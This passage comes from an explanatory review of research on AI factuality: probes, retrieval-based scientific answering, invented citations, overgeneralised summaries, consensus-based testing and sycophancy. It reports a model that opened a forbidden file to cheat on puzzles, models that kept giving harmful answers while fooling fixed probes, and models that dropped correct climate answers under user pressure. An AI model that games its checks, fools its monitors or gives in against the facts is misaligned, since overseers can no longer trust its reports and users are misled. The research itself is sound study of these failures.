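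The results suggest that this worked. According to Gemini's grading, the share of correctly flagged errors that Gemma resolved rose from 17% to 52% during training, so the rising reward reflected better responses. The classification probe caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% afterwards, when no corrections were inserted. The reward probes also chose responses equally well from the trained model's activity and from the frozen copy's. But Prasad and colleagues stopped training after 360 steps, and they accept that longer training might change this.

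Later experiments show that a model can escape the probe much more easily when training sends gradients through the probe than when it uses the probe's reading as an ordinary reward. An ordinary reward only makes high-scoring answers more likely. With gradients, the training algorithm calculates how each parameter affects the reading and adjusts the parameters to lower it directly.

Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen used this direct method in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). When they kept the probes fixed, the models soon satisfied them completely but went on giving harmful answers. When they updated the probes after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer. The same approach raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and a newly fitted probe could still detect dishonesty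 almost perfectly. However, the honesty test measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, so a model that sincerely repeated a misconception would pass.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, compared the two methods directly. They gave Qwen3.5-9B arithmetic puzzles along with a file containing the target number, which it was told not to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to open the file every time. Every version that penalized the probe's reading nearly eliminated the cheating, but the versions differed in what happened to the original probe:

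| How the reading entered training | Original probe's accuracy | New probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98% | – |
| As a reward only | 87–90% | 97–98% |
| With gradients through the probe | 57% | 97–98% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the original probe had become almost useless where gradients passed through it. A new probe could still find the information in the model. In a separate experiment on harmful answers, 400 updates with gradients through the original probe lowered its AUROC to 0.30, so it usually rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones.

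These findings support the design of *Features as Rewards*, but neither later study tested hallucination, and Fel and colleagues also work at Goodfire. Refitting a probe is harder for factual errors than for cheating, because a program can record whether a model opened a file, while a new probe for false claims requires another round of paid fact-checking. The forum post *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the critics' case against the straightforward form of such training but supports research into other forms.

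### What a probe cannot know

A probe can only use information that the model contains. When the model with training data from 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Olympic host, its internal activity should look much as it does for any well-established fact, so the probe has no signal that the answer is wrong. Fitting the probe on up-to-date labels would help only a little. It might learn that claims about the "latest" event are often false, but it could not identify which of them had changed since 2023. The correction probe has the same limit, because the model's data contains nothing to confirm that Paris hosted the Games in 2024.

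Mistakes in the science of the day are equally hard to detect. A probe might catch a popular myth if the training text also contained the evidence against it, because the model could then represent the myth differently from an accepted fact. The 1940 textbooks contain no such evidence about the human chromosome count, so the activity of the model trained only on them cannot show that 48 is wrong.

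Farquhar and colleagues suggest using signs of uncertainty to decide when a system should search for more information. This would save money on questions the model can answer reliably from memory. But questions whose answers change over time, such as those about the Olympics, need a search however confident the model appears, because the system's probe may not detect any uncertainty.

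## Answering scientific questions from retrieved papers

Retrieval can supply information missing from a model's training data, including research published after training ended. The system still has to find the right documents and report them correctly. Citing a paper for each claim lets readers check whether the system has done both.

In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) describe a system that answers scientific questions by retrieving material from a store of 45 million open-access papers. Most of the team worked at the University of Washington or the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Nature* published a later version in February 2026 (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026), but the figures here come from the 2024 version. Lead author Akari Asai said the team built its own store because an early version that used Google's search data sometimes cited only one paper, or a random blog post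 (University of Washington, *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research*, 2026).

### One question, step by step

One test question is whether microcapsules can cross the blood-brain barrier. Microcapsules are tiny shells that can carry drugs or living cells, and the barrier is a layer of cells that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. Asai and colleagues published the final answer but not the steps behind it, so the details of the steps below are illustrative.

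To build the store, the developers split each paper into blocks of 250 words and attached the paper's title to each block, which produced 234 million passages. An encoder program turned each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects have similar vectors.

The encoder also turns the question into a vector, and the retriever fetches the 100 passages with the closest vectors. These could include a passage about "alginate beads" that never uses the word "microcapsule". A language model also writes search keywords, such as "microcapsule brain delivery", and the system looks up the ten most-cited papers for each in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research. A web search limited to academic sites adds up to ten more results. If one of these results is behind a paywall, the system uses only its abstract.

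The encoder processes questions and passages separately, so some of the passages it finds share the question's subject but don't help answer it. A second model, the reranker, processes each passage together with the question and scores the passage's relevance. It might rank a passage on how capsules reach the brain above one on how to manufacture them. The system also favors papers with many citations and accepts at most three passages from any paper. It keeps the top ten passages, so the first draft draws on four to ten papers.

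**The draft.** A language model writes an answer from these passages and marks each claim with the number of the passage behind it.

In the feedback loop, the same model writes up to three comments on its draft. For example, it might comment that the answer covers only alginate capsules and include a search query for lipid capsules. The system then retrieves more passages, and the model revises the answer one comment at a time.

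Finally, the model checks that the retrieved passages support every claim that needs a citation, and adds missing citations. However, it may attach the closest available passage to a claim it has already written, even if that passage supports the claim poorly.

The published answer, from a version of OpenScholar that used GPT-4o, made an error in its first main claim. It stated that alginate capsules 100–200 micrometres wide can "effectively bypass" the barrier, and cited a real paper on small alginate capsules for delivering gene products to the rodent brain. It then described the capsules' strength "during and after crossing". But the brain's capillaries are less than about 10 micrometres wide, so the capsules could not travel through them to reach the barrier. The cited study probably concerned capsules implanted in the brain, which do not need to cross the barrier.

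### How experts wrote and graded the test

Asai and colleagues tested OpenScholar on ScholarQABench, a benchmark they built with 2,967 new questions from experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. The benchmark also includes three older sets of questions that can each be answered from a single paper. Most of the new questions have no reference answer, so for those the researchers could score only the citations.

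For 100 computer science questions, experts listed the points that a good answer should contain, an average of 4.4 per question. A language model scores each answer's correctness, basing 60% of the score on these points and 40% on length, expertise, citations and excerpts. The experts could revise their lists after seeing answers from four AI services, including GPT-4o, and this may have made the lists more favorable to AI answers. Asai and colleagues also found that experts often asked for background that the question did not strictly require, and that language models are good at supplying it.

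The citation score combines two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation whose citations support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that are both supportive and necessary. With P for precision and R for recall, the score is:

citation F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The table gives results on the computer science questions. All the systems date from 2024, and GPT-4o is the May version.

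| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from memory | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with basic retrieval | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| OpenScholar with a specially trained Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| PaperQA2, a literature-review agent | 45.6 | 48.0 |
| Perplexity Pro, a commercial search service | 40.0 | not measured |

PaperQA2 may do better in normal use, because the researchers could give it only freely available papers.

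The reranker improved OpenScholar's citations the most. Without it, citation F1 fell from 39.5 to 22.9 with GPT-4o and from 47.9 to 28.2 with the small model. Removing the feedback loop lowered GPT-4o's score to 31.0 but raised the small model's to 50.2, so a weaker model may gain little from commenting on its own drafts.

For another 108 questions, experts wrote full answers with citations, without using AI tools, taking 56 minutes per answer on average. Sixteen experts then compared these answers with AI answers, but none judged a question they had written. They preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the human answer in 70% of comparisons, preferred the human answer in 23%, and rated the two equal in the rest. They preferred the small model to the human answer in 51% of comparisons, and GPT-4o without retrieval in 32%.

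OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, which could have influenced the experts. But when the researchers shortened 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about the length of the human ones, the experts still preferred them or called a tie in 75% of cases. The experts most often cited coverage as the reason for their choices.

Broad coverage can hide errors, as the microcapsule answer shows. The expert preferred it to the human answer because it listed more kinds of capsule, and gave it full marks for coverage and relevance. But the human answer had reported that the best particles measure 10–100 nanometres, at least a thousand times smaller than the alginate capsules. Experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, and Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have paid more attention to writing quality than to factual accuracy.

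The researchers also report that OpenScholar cites as accurately as human experts. On an automatic checker, the experts' citations had a precision of 44.4% and a recall of 41.5%, compared with 42.5% and 43.2% for the small OpenScholar model. Scientists who spent an hour on an answer probably didn't get more than half of their citations wrong. The checker evaluates each sentence separately, so it misses support from a citation in the next sentence. Its scores are therefore better for comparing systems than for estimating how often they make errors.

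Newer models score much higher than older ones on ScholarQA-CS2, the successor to the computer science questions. In *AstaBench* (2025), a simple search agent scored 53.3 with GPT-4o and 79.8 with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Elicit, a commercial literature-search service, scored 85.5. These scores can't be compared with those on the original questions.

### Papers that do not exist

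A citation can fail because the paper does not exist, does not support the claim, or supports it but is weak, outdated or retracted. Asai and colleagues found that when GPT-4o answered without retrieving papers, 78.7% of the papers it cited in computer science and 94.8% of those in biomedicine did not exist. OpenScholar's small model cited no nonexistent papers, because each of its citations points to a passage the system retrieved.

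Later models still invent references when they answer from memory. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references and searched for them in three research databases. The share without a good match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, both 2025 models. All ten models invented more references when asked for recent work than for classic work, perhaps because less of the training text mentions recent papers. When at least three models cited the same paper, it was real 95.6% of the time.

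*GhostCite* (2026) reports rates from 14% to 95% for 13 models, including 51% for GPT-5. The gap between GPT-5's rate and that of a smaller version in Naser's test suggests that these rates depend heavily on the prompts and on how strictly researchers match references. Online search had no consistent effect in *GhostCite*, possibly because a chatbot with a search tool can still write a reference from memory, whereas OpenScholar ties each citation to a retrieved passage.

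Deep-research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, also cite pages that do not exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that ten systems cited. They counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of it. By this measure, two deep-research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for eight models that ran a simpler search. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of only 3.5%, so deep research does not necessarily lead to more invented addresses.

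Broken links are the easiest of these failures to fix, because a program can test every address. Rao and colleagues gave three models from 2025 a tool that does this and let them correct their answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool helped GPT-5 nano less, because this smaller model kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

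### Papers that do not support the claim

A citation can link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to research questions on a wide range of subjects and write reports with citations. A program fetched each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The table shows results for five of the models, released between late 2025 and early 2026.

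| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

The judge found no support for more than half of the cited claims in GPT-5.4's report, but a reader who only clicked on the links would find little wrong with it.

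When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. Asai and colleagues found that the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B also gave worse answers and citations when it received more than ten passages. Longer searches may also lead a model to make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

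The test probably overstates the problem. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it, including any the model did not take from that source. If the judge is unsure about a claim, it counts the claim as unsupported. These rules apply to every model, so they don't explain why Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better than the others. Companies have since released stronger models, which may also do better.

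### Weak, outdated and retracted papers

A citation that supports its claim is still of little use if the paper is unreliable. Experts who reviewed OpenScholar's answers complained that some cited papers were outdated or less representative than others in the field. One noted that an answer about experimental techniques for cooling tiny particles cited theoretical papers.

OpenScholar ranks much-cited papers higher, which helps filter out obscure work but also favors older papers, since they have had more time to collect citations. On an unsettled question, this may lower the ranking of a new paper that challenges the leading hypothesis. It can even raise the ranking of a paper that a journal has retracted for serious errors or misconduct. In 2010, *The Lancet* retracted a 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, but it is still heavily cited, often by papers that criticize it.

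Language models rarely recognize retracted papers from memory. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles to three open models without internet access. The models wrongly classed 82% (GPT OSS 120B), 84% (Gemma 3 27B) and 88% (DeepSeek R1 72B) of the articles as not retracted. When a model did identify a retraction, the reason it gave was often wrong, even when it was detailed.

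Thelwall counted only 28 false claims of retraction when the models received the titles and abstracts of 34,070 valid articles. This is weak evidence that the models can distinguish retracted articles from valid ones, because a model that never reported a retraction would have made no false claims.

A chatbot with web access could find a retraction notice if it searched for one, so Thelwall's results may not apply to it. A system that retrieves papers could also check each one against a database of retractions before the model writes an answer. Asai and colleagues do not describe such a check in OpenScholar. This check would be easy to add, but it would not catch poor studies that no journal has retracted.

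### Correct citations and a wrong conclusion

An answer can cite a sound and relevant study and still misreport its findings. In one clinical trial of young people with type 2 diabetes, the drug dulaglutide, given at one of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo after 26 weeks. Llama 3.3 70B summarized the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary left out the doses, the length of the trial and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety that was absent from the study's conclusion. A citation checker might accept this summary because the paper is real and does report a benefit.

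This example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, who compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The texts were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Two experts coded whether each text or summary drew a broad conclusion. They looked for three signs:

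- a general statement about a whole group, such as "the drug helps patients", instead of the patients in the study;
- the present tense where the study used the past;
- a recommendation where the study only described a result.

The table shows the share of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained at least one of these signs. Of the original abstracts, 20% did. Peters and Chin-Yee tested these models in March 2025. They first used a simple request for a summary, then tested some of the models with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

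| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, but did not test this. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, worked better. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

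The models also did worse than human experts. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the AI summaries of full medical articles with summaries that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. If half of the human summaries had contained one, about 83% of the AI summaries would have.

These figures measure changes in wording, not all of which mislead. In one of the study's examples of overgeneralization, a DeepSeek summary changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a statement linking bariatric surgery to fewer cancers. Few readers would draw a different conclusion because of that change. The dulaglutide summary is much more serious, because a doctor could take it as evidence that the drug is safe in the long term. The study counts both as overgeneralizations, so its figures can't be used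 to tell how many summaries were dangerous.

A summary can also be wrong because of which studies it includes. Suppose ten trials of a supplement found no effect and two small ones found a benefit. An answer that accurately reports only the two small trials would pass a check of every citation, but its conclusion would contradict most of the evidence. OpenScholar's feedback loop could correct this by searching for the other trials, but only if the model's comments on its draft identified the omission.

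## Testing whether answers agree with scientific consensus

A chatbot can cite sound papers and still contradict most of the evidence. To detect this, testers compare its answers with what experts have concluded from the research as a whole. They can find these conclusions in assessment reports, systematic reviews or surveys of experts.

### How consensus becomes an answer key

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, brings together hundreds of scientists to assess published research. They give many of their statements a confidence level: very low, low, medium, high or very high. The level depends on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Statements with very low confidence rarely reach the final reports.

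*ClimateX* (2023) hid these confidence levels in 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment and tested whether language models could restore them.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer's classification can serve as a similar answer key. Its five groups range from "carcinogenic to humans" to "probably not carcinogenic". They are based on how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not on how many cancers it causes. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in the top group, but smoking causes far more cancer, so a chatbot would be wrong to call them equally dangerous.

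In a systematic review, researchers use rules they set in advance to search for all the studies on a question, then weigh the results together. This makes it harder to overlook studies that found no effect. Many reviews also rate how certain the combined evidence is.

Surveys of experts can help where no assessment or review exists, but they don't measure how good the experts' reasons are. The result also depends on who counts as an expert. If 55% of respondents favor one hypothesis and 45% another, the answer key should record a split, because a chatbot that reported only the majority view would mislead users.

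### The right direction with the wrong confidence

In 2021, the IPCC stated with medium confidence that human influence had made fire weather (the hot, dry and windy conditions in which wildfires spread) more frequent in some regions of every inhabited continent. Suppose one chatbot says the evidence points this way but is not yet strong, and another says scientists have proved it beyond doubt. A true-or-false test would pass both, because both have the direction right. On a scale where low confidence is 0, medium is 1, high is 2 and very high is 3, the second chatbot is overconfident by two levels.

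*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) used this scale to score models on 300 of the ClimateX sentences. Random guessing among the four levels would be correct about 25% of the time.

| Who or what chose the level | Correct |
|---|---|
| Three educated non-experts | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48.7% |
| A small classifier trained on the other ClimateX sentences | 53.7% |
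| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search | 89.3% |

Most models overstated the experts' confidence, especially for statements that the IPCC rated low or medium. GPT-4o overstated it by an average of 0.28 levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error without search was only 0.07 levels, but it still got more than half of the labels wrong, so errors in opposite directions must have largely cancelled out. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more time to reason made it more overconfident.

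The result with search does not show that the model can judge evidence the IPCC has not rated. The test sentences come word for word from public IPCC reports that print the confidence level after each one, so a model with web access could have looked up the answers. Looking them up is still useful to someone asking about an IPCC statement.

Tamang (2025), in *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, found that models often overestimated the effects of climate change compared with statements in the IPCC's 2023 report, and that they exaggerated more when told to answer as a climate scientist.

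### When a user disagrees

A model may drop a correct answer when the user objects. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports on a UNESCO and University College London study of up to 33 models. The best models answered 88–96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly, but only 71–77% of questions about whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. Average accuracy was 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili.

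The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement and later with claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned correct answers, and some endorsed claims such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first objection. This figure excludes answers that never changed, so the share of all correct answers that models abandoned at the first objection may be lower.

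Models resisted pressure much better in another test. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user push a wrong answer three times in a row. By the end, eight models had adopted it in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts and 29.7% of those about logic puzzles that required combining many clues. Plain repetition worked about as well as false arguments or emotional appeals.

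The two results can both be right, because a model that gives way only once in a hundred conversations does still sometimes give way. The UNESCO test also added fabricated evidence, while Yang and colleagues used mostly simple facts from science, civics and medicine.

Models may also give in because they did not know the answer. On the hard puzzles, Yang and colleagues found that models gave in during 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not solve and 3.5% of those about puzzles they could solve. *SPINE* (2026), a test of longer arguments, therefore records a wrong first answer as ignorance and counts only later changes as giving in to pressure. A model that does not know the science needs better information, while one that abandons a correct answer needs training to keep it.

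### Three responses to a skeptical user

In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested whether doubt alone makes models shift to false balance, presenting an established finding and its rejection as equally credible. Cheon collected 135,000 responses about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

Some questions were about an established fact, such as whether human activity is the main cause of warming since 1950. Others presented a common myth as the user's own belief, for the model to correct. Each question came in five wordings and with four user attitudes: neutral, concerned, mildly skeptical and strongly skeptical. The concerned version was a control to show whether the models responded to skepticism or to any user with an opinion.

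A language model graded the answers from 0 to 3 for agreement with the consensus, but nearly all of them scored close to 3, so Cheon relied instead on how often the answers used phrases that assert the consensus, hedge or suggest false balance. The table compares strongly skeptical questions with neutral ones on climate change.

| Model | Change in rate of consensus phrases | Cheon's name for the response |
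|---|---|---|
| Llama | +0.119 (from 0.066 to 0.185) | Reactive assertion |
| Qwen | +0.054 | Surface hedging |
| Mistral | +0.002 | Non-response |

None of the models shifted to false balance in these single answers. When the user was skeptical, Llama asserted the consensus almost three times as often, Qwen asserted it somewhat more often but in a softer tone, and Mistral hardly changed. A concerned user had almost no effect on any model's answers.

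Counting phrases is a crude way to measure a position, so Cheon also had an independent judge compare pairs of Llama's answers. The judge found the answer to the skeptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, a real but modest shift from the 50% expected by chance. Sounding more assertive does no harm on the settled facts in this test, but a model that responded to doubt about fire weather by sounding more certain would move further from the IPCC's medium confidence.

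For vaccines, Llama's rate of consensus phrases rose by only 0.049 on factual questions and fell by 0.050 when it corrected myths, whereas it rose by 0.133 for climate myths. Llama therefore rebutted vaccine myths less firmly when the user seemed to believe them. Qwen responded to factual questions about vaccines almost as it did to those about climate, so this weakness does not affect all models.

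Longer conversations also changed how assertively the models answered. Over five increasingly skeptical turns about climate change, Llama's average assertiveness score fell only from 2.63 to 2.54, but this masked a drop of 0.38 on established facts and a rise of 0.50 on myths. Qwen's score fell by 0.22, while Mistral's rose by 0.17. Cheon used few questions per condition in this test, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain, but the results qualify his finding that models do not retreat.

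### What the internal analysis adds

Cheon trained probes to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly skeptical. The best probes were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. He concludes that Qwen detects the skepticism and keeps its position, while Mistral seems steady only because it mostly fails to detect it. He calls Mistral's steadiness accidental robustness and expects it to fail when the pressure lasts longer or the subject changes.

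This explanation goes further than the evidence. The published error margins correspond to about 50 examples per model, a small sample for showing that a signal is absent. A more flexible probe did even worse on Mistral, at 46%, which could mean that there was no signal or that there were too few examples to find it. A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the skeptical and neutral prompts use different words, and the probe may have detected those words rather than a representation of what the user believes.

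To test whether the internal signal affects behavior, Cheon copied Llama's activity from a neutral question into its processing of a skeptical one. This restored the neutral behavior in half the cases, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.39), and Cheon treats it as only suggestive. Regardless of the internal analysis, testers should cover several subjects and use multi-turn conversations, since a single climate question would not have revealed Llama's weaker rebuttals of vaccine myths.

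A user's doubts about one subject may also affect a chatbot's answers on another. The campaign group Global Witness wrote two personas, one of whom told chatbots that he disliked scientists and thought vaccines were dangerous. According to The Nerve, such users received climate denial content. The skeptics in Cheon's test doubted only the finding they asked about, so the test would not have detected this effect.

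### Right verdicts for different reasons

A model can also agree with experts by luck or for a bad reason. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) examines the reasoning behind verdicts on 84 false health claims. Each claim misrepresented a real study that it cited, and a reviewer at the fact-checking site Health Feedback had explained the error.

The researchers broke each explanation into chains that link the relevant part of the study to a type of faulty reasoning, such as a hasty generalization. A model's chain matched the expert's if it named the same type of fault and three language models judged its parts similar enough in meaning to the expert's. The last column of the table gives the share of the 84 claims for which the model reached the right verdict and gave at least one matching chain.

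| Model | Right verdict without the study | With the study, short instructions | With the study, detailed instructions | Reasoning matched the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 32.5% | 74.6% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 19.8% | 44.6% | 8.3% |

All three models did better without the study than with it. They may have memorized the claims, or published reviews of them, during training. The studies may also have led them to wrong answers, since each one contains some finding that seems to support the false claim. Or the models may simply tend to call any claim false. The test contains no true claims, so a model that rejected every claim would score 100%.

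A model's reasoning can differ from an expert reviewer's and still be right, because a reviewer need not list every fault in a claim. One reviewer faulted a claim about the drug hydroxychloroquine for generalizing too hastily. A model found the same fault and added that the claim left out relevant evidence, and the researchers accepted this second objection as valid. They accepted 80–87% of each model's reasoning chains, either because the chain matched the expert's or because it was true to the study, relevant and sufficient to justify the verdict.

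These acceptance rates depend on lenient checking. In the first check, 49.6% of Qwen's chains did not match the expert's but were supported by the study. One author then rechecked the rejected chains, knowing which model had written them, and the figure rose to 81.1%. GPT-5 and the two other models also judged relevance and sufficiency. Ghafoor and colleagues recommend that people make the final judgment and use the models' explanations as an aid.

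When given the full study and detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same verdict on every claim in all three runs, but fewer than half of those verdicts were right. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 76.2% right in a single run under the same conditions.

### Answers that change from day to day

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has measured the instability of chatbot answers over a longer period. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They graded the responses to 22 questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

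Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods associated with the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A few answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

These were mostly civic questions, but the method would suit scientific ones. A chatbot that answers correctly nine days out of ten will probably pass a single test, but if its errors are independent, it has only a 35% chance of passing ten daily tests in a row. Daily testing can also reveal changes that come from the company rather than from chance, such as a new version of the model or different search results.

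### Equal scores and different answers

Two models with the same score may get different questions right. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Pairs of models with more than 60% accuracy disagreed on 16–38% of the questions. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the range was 17–32%.

If two models each got 70% of questions right and made their errors independently, exactly one of them would be right on 42% of the questions. The actual disagreement is lower, so leading models probably share many errors. Asking a second chatbot therefore gives some check on the first, but a weaker one than if their errors were independent. The maximum possible disagreement also falls as models improve, since two models with 90% accuracy can disagree on at most 20% of the questions.

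Differences in the errors language models make can alter the results of research. Scientists increasingly use these models to label text, for instance to find side effects in patients' records. Yang and Wang simulated a study of a drug whose true effect on side effects was 1.0 on their statistical scale. One simulated labeler was right 85% of the time and made its errors at random, which gave an estimated effect of 0.62. The other two were right about 94% of the time. The one that mostly missed side effects in patients who took the drug gave an estimate of 0.37, and the one that mostly missed them in the comparison group gave 1.43.

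The same problem appeared in real studies. In a trial of a reading program with 5,494 children, the estimated effect on writing about social studies was 0.44 when humans graded the essays, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 when eight language models graded them. In a study of Russian state television, the original labels showed that officials were more likely to appear in good economic news than in bad. Labels from two of the eight models reversed this finding. If a systematic review includes such studies, errors by language models could affect the answer key for testing other models. Repeating the analysis with several models, as Yang and Wang suggest, would expose some of these errors, but not those the models share.

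### An official page is not the consensus

Answer keys also go out of date. The IPCC's 2021 report covered only papers that journals had accepted by the end of January that year. A chatbot that draws on later research may correctly contradict the report, so a test should include the date of its answer key.

An official source can also change when the science has not. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism, which had said that studies show no link. The new text calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed with an asterisk. According to a note on the page, the heading was kept because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee.

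No large new study had overturned the earlier findings. A 2019 Danish study of more than 650,000 children found that those who received the MMR vaccine were 7% less likely to be diagnosed with autism, with a margin of error from 15% less likely to 2% more likely. A World Health Organization expert committee reviewed the research again in December 2025 and found no causal link.

The new wording relies on the fact that no study can prove a risk is exactly zero. The Danish result does not rule out an increase of 1%, but it makes a large one very unlikely. Researchers have studied MMR more thoroughly than some other infant vaccines, and a careful answer could include this without implying that the question is open.

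A test that used the CDC's page as its answer key would suddenly have started marking answers that agreed with the scientific consensus as wrong. A chatbot that favors government websites when it searches could also start treating the consensus as wrong, while one that retrieves studies and reviews would find mostly the same evidence as before. The same problem would arise under China's accuracy clause if "mainstream perception" meant the official position.

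If a user asks what the CDC's page says about vaccines and autism, the answer should accurately report the new text. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, the answer should say that large studies have found no link, and it could add that the CDC's page now says otherwise. Testers could ask both questions, with web search on and off, to see whether a chatbot distinguishes between them. Cheon's results on vaccines cannot show this because the three models he tested predate the change to the page.

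### An expectation is not a result

Experts can also share an expectation that turns out to be wrong. Computer scientists have long asked how the number of steps needed to multiply two large square matrices, or tables of numbers, grows with their size. For matrices with n rows and n columns, the number of steps grows roughly as n raised to some power, and the lowest possible power is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. The method taught in school has a power of 3. The exponent cannot be less than 2, because the answer alone has n² entries.

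In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Decades of work had lowered the best proven upper bound to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes the work. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. The November paper added the proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalized in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes about a trillion steps with the school method and a billion with an exponent of 9/4. An exponent of 2 would have reduced that to 100 million.

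A survey in 2025 might have found that most experts expected the exponent to be 2. A test that used this majority view as its answer key would have marked a false answer correct. Researchers had proved only that the exponent lay between 2 and about 2.37, a range that includes the new value. A chatbot would have described the science correctly if it had given this range and added that many researchers expected 2 but nobody had proved it. That answer is now out of date, and a model trained before the proof will need retrieval to correct it.

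## What factual training can cost in openness

A model that has learned the accepted answer to a question may give it even when the user asked for something else. For example, a student who asks for the chromosome count given in a 1940 textbook needs the book's figure, even though it is wrong. Training for accuracy could make this mistake more common and make answers to open questions more alike. Most of the evidence on both risks comes from models trained for other purposes, so it shows the possible problems more clearly than their cause.

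### Summaries that change the document

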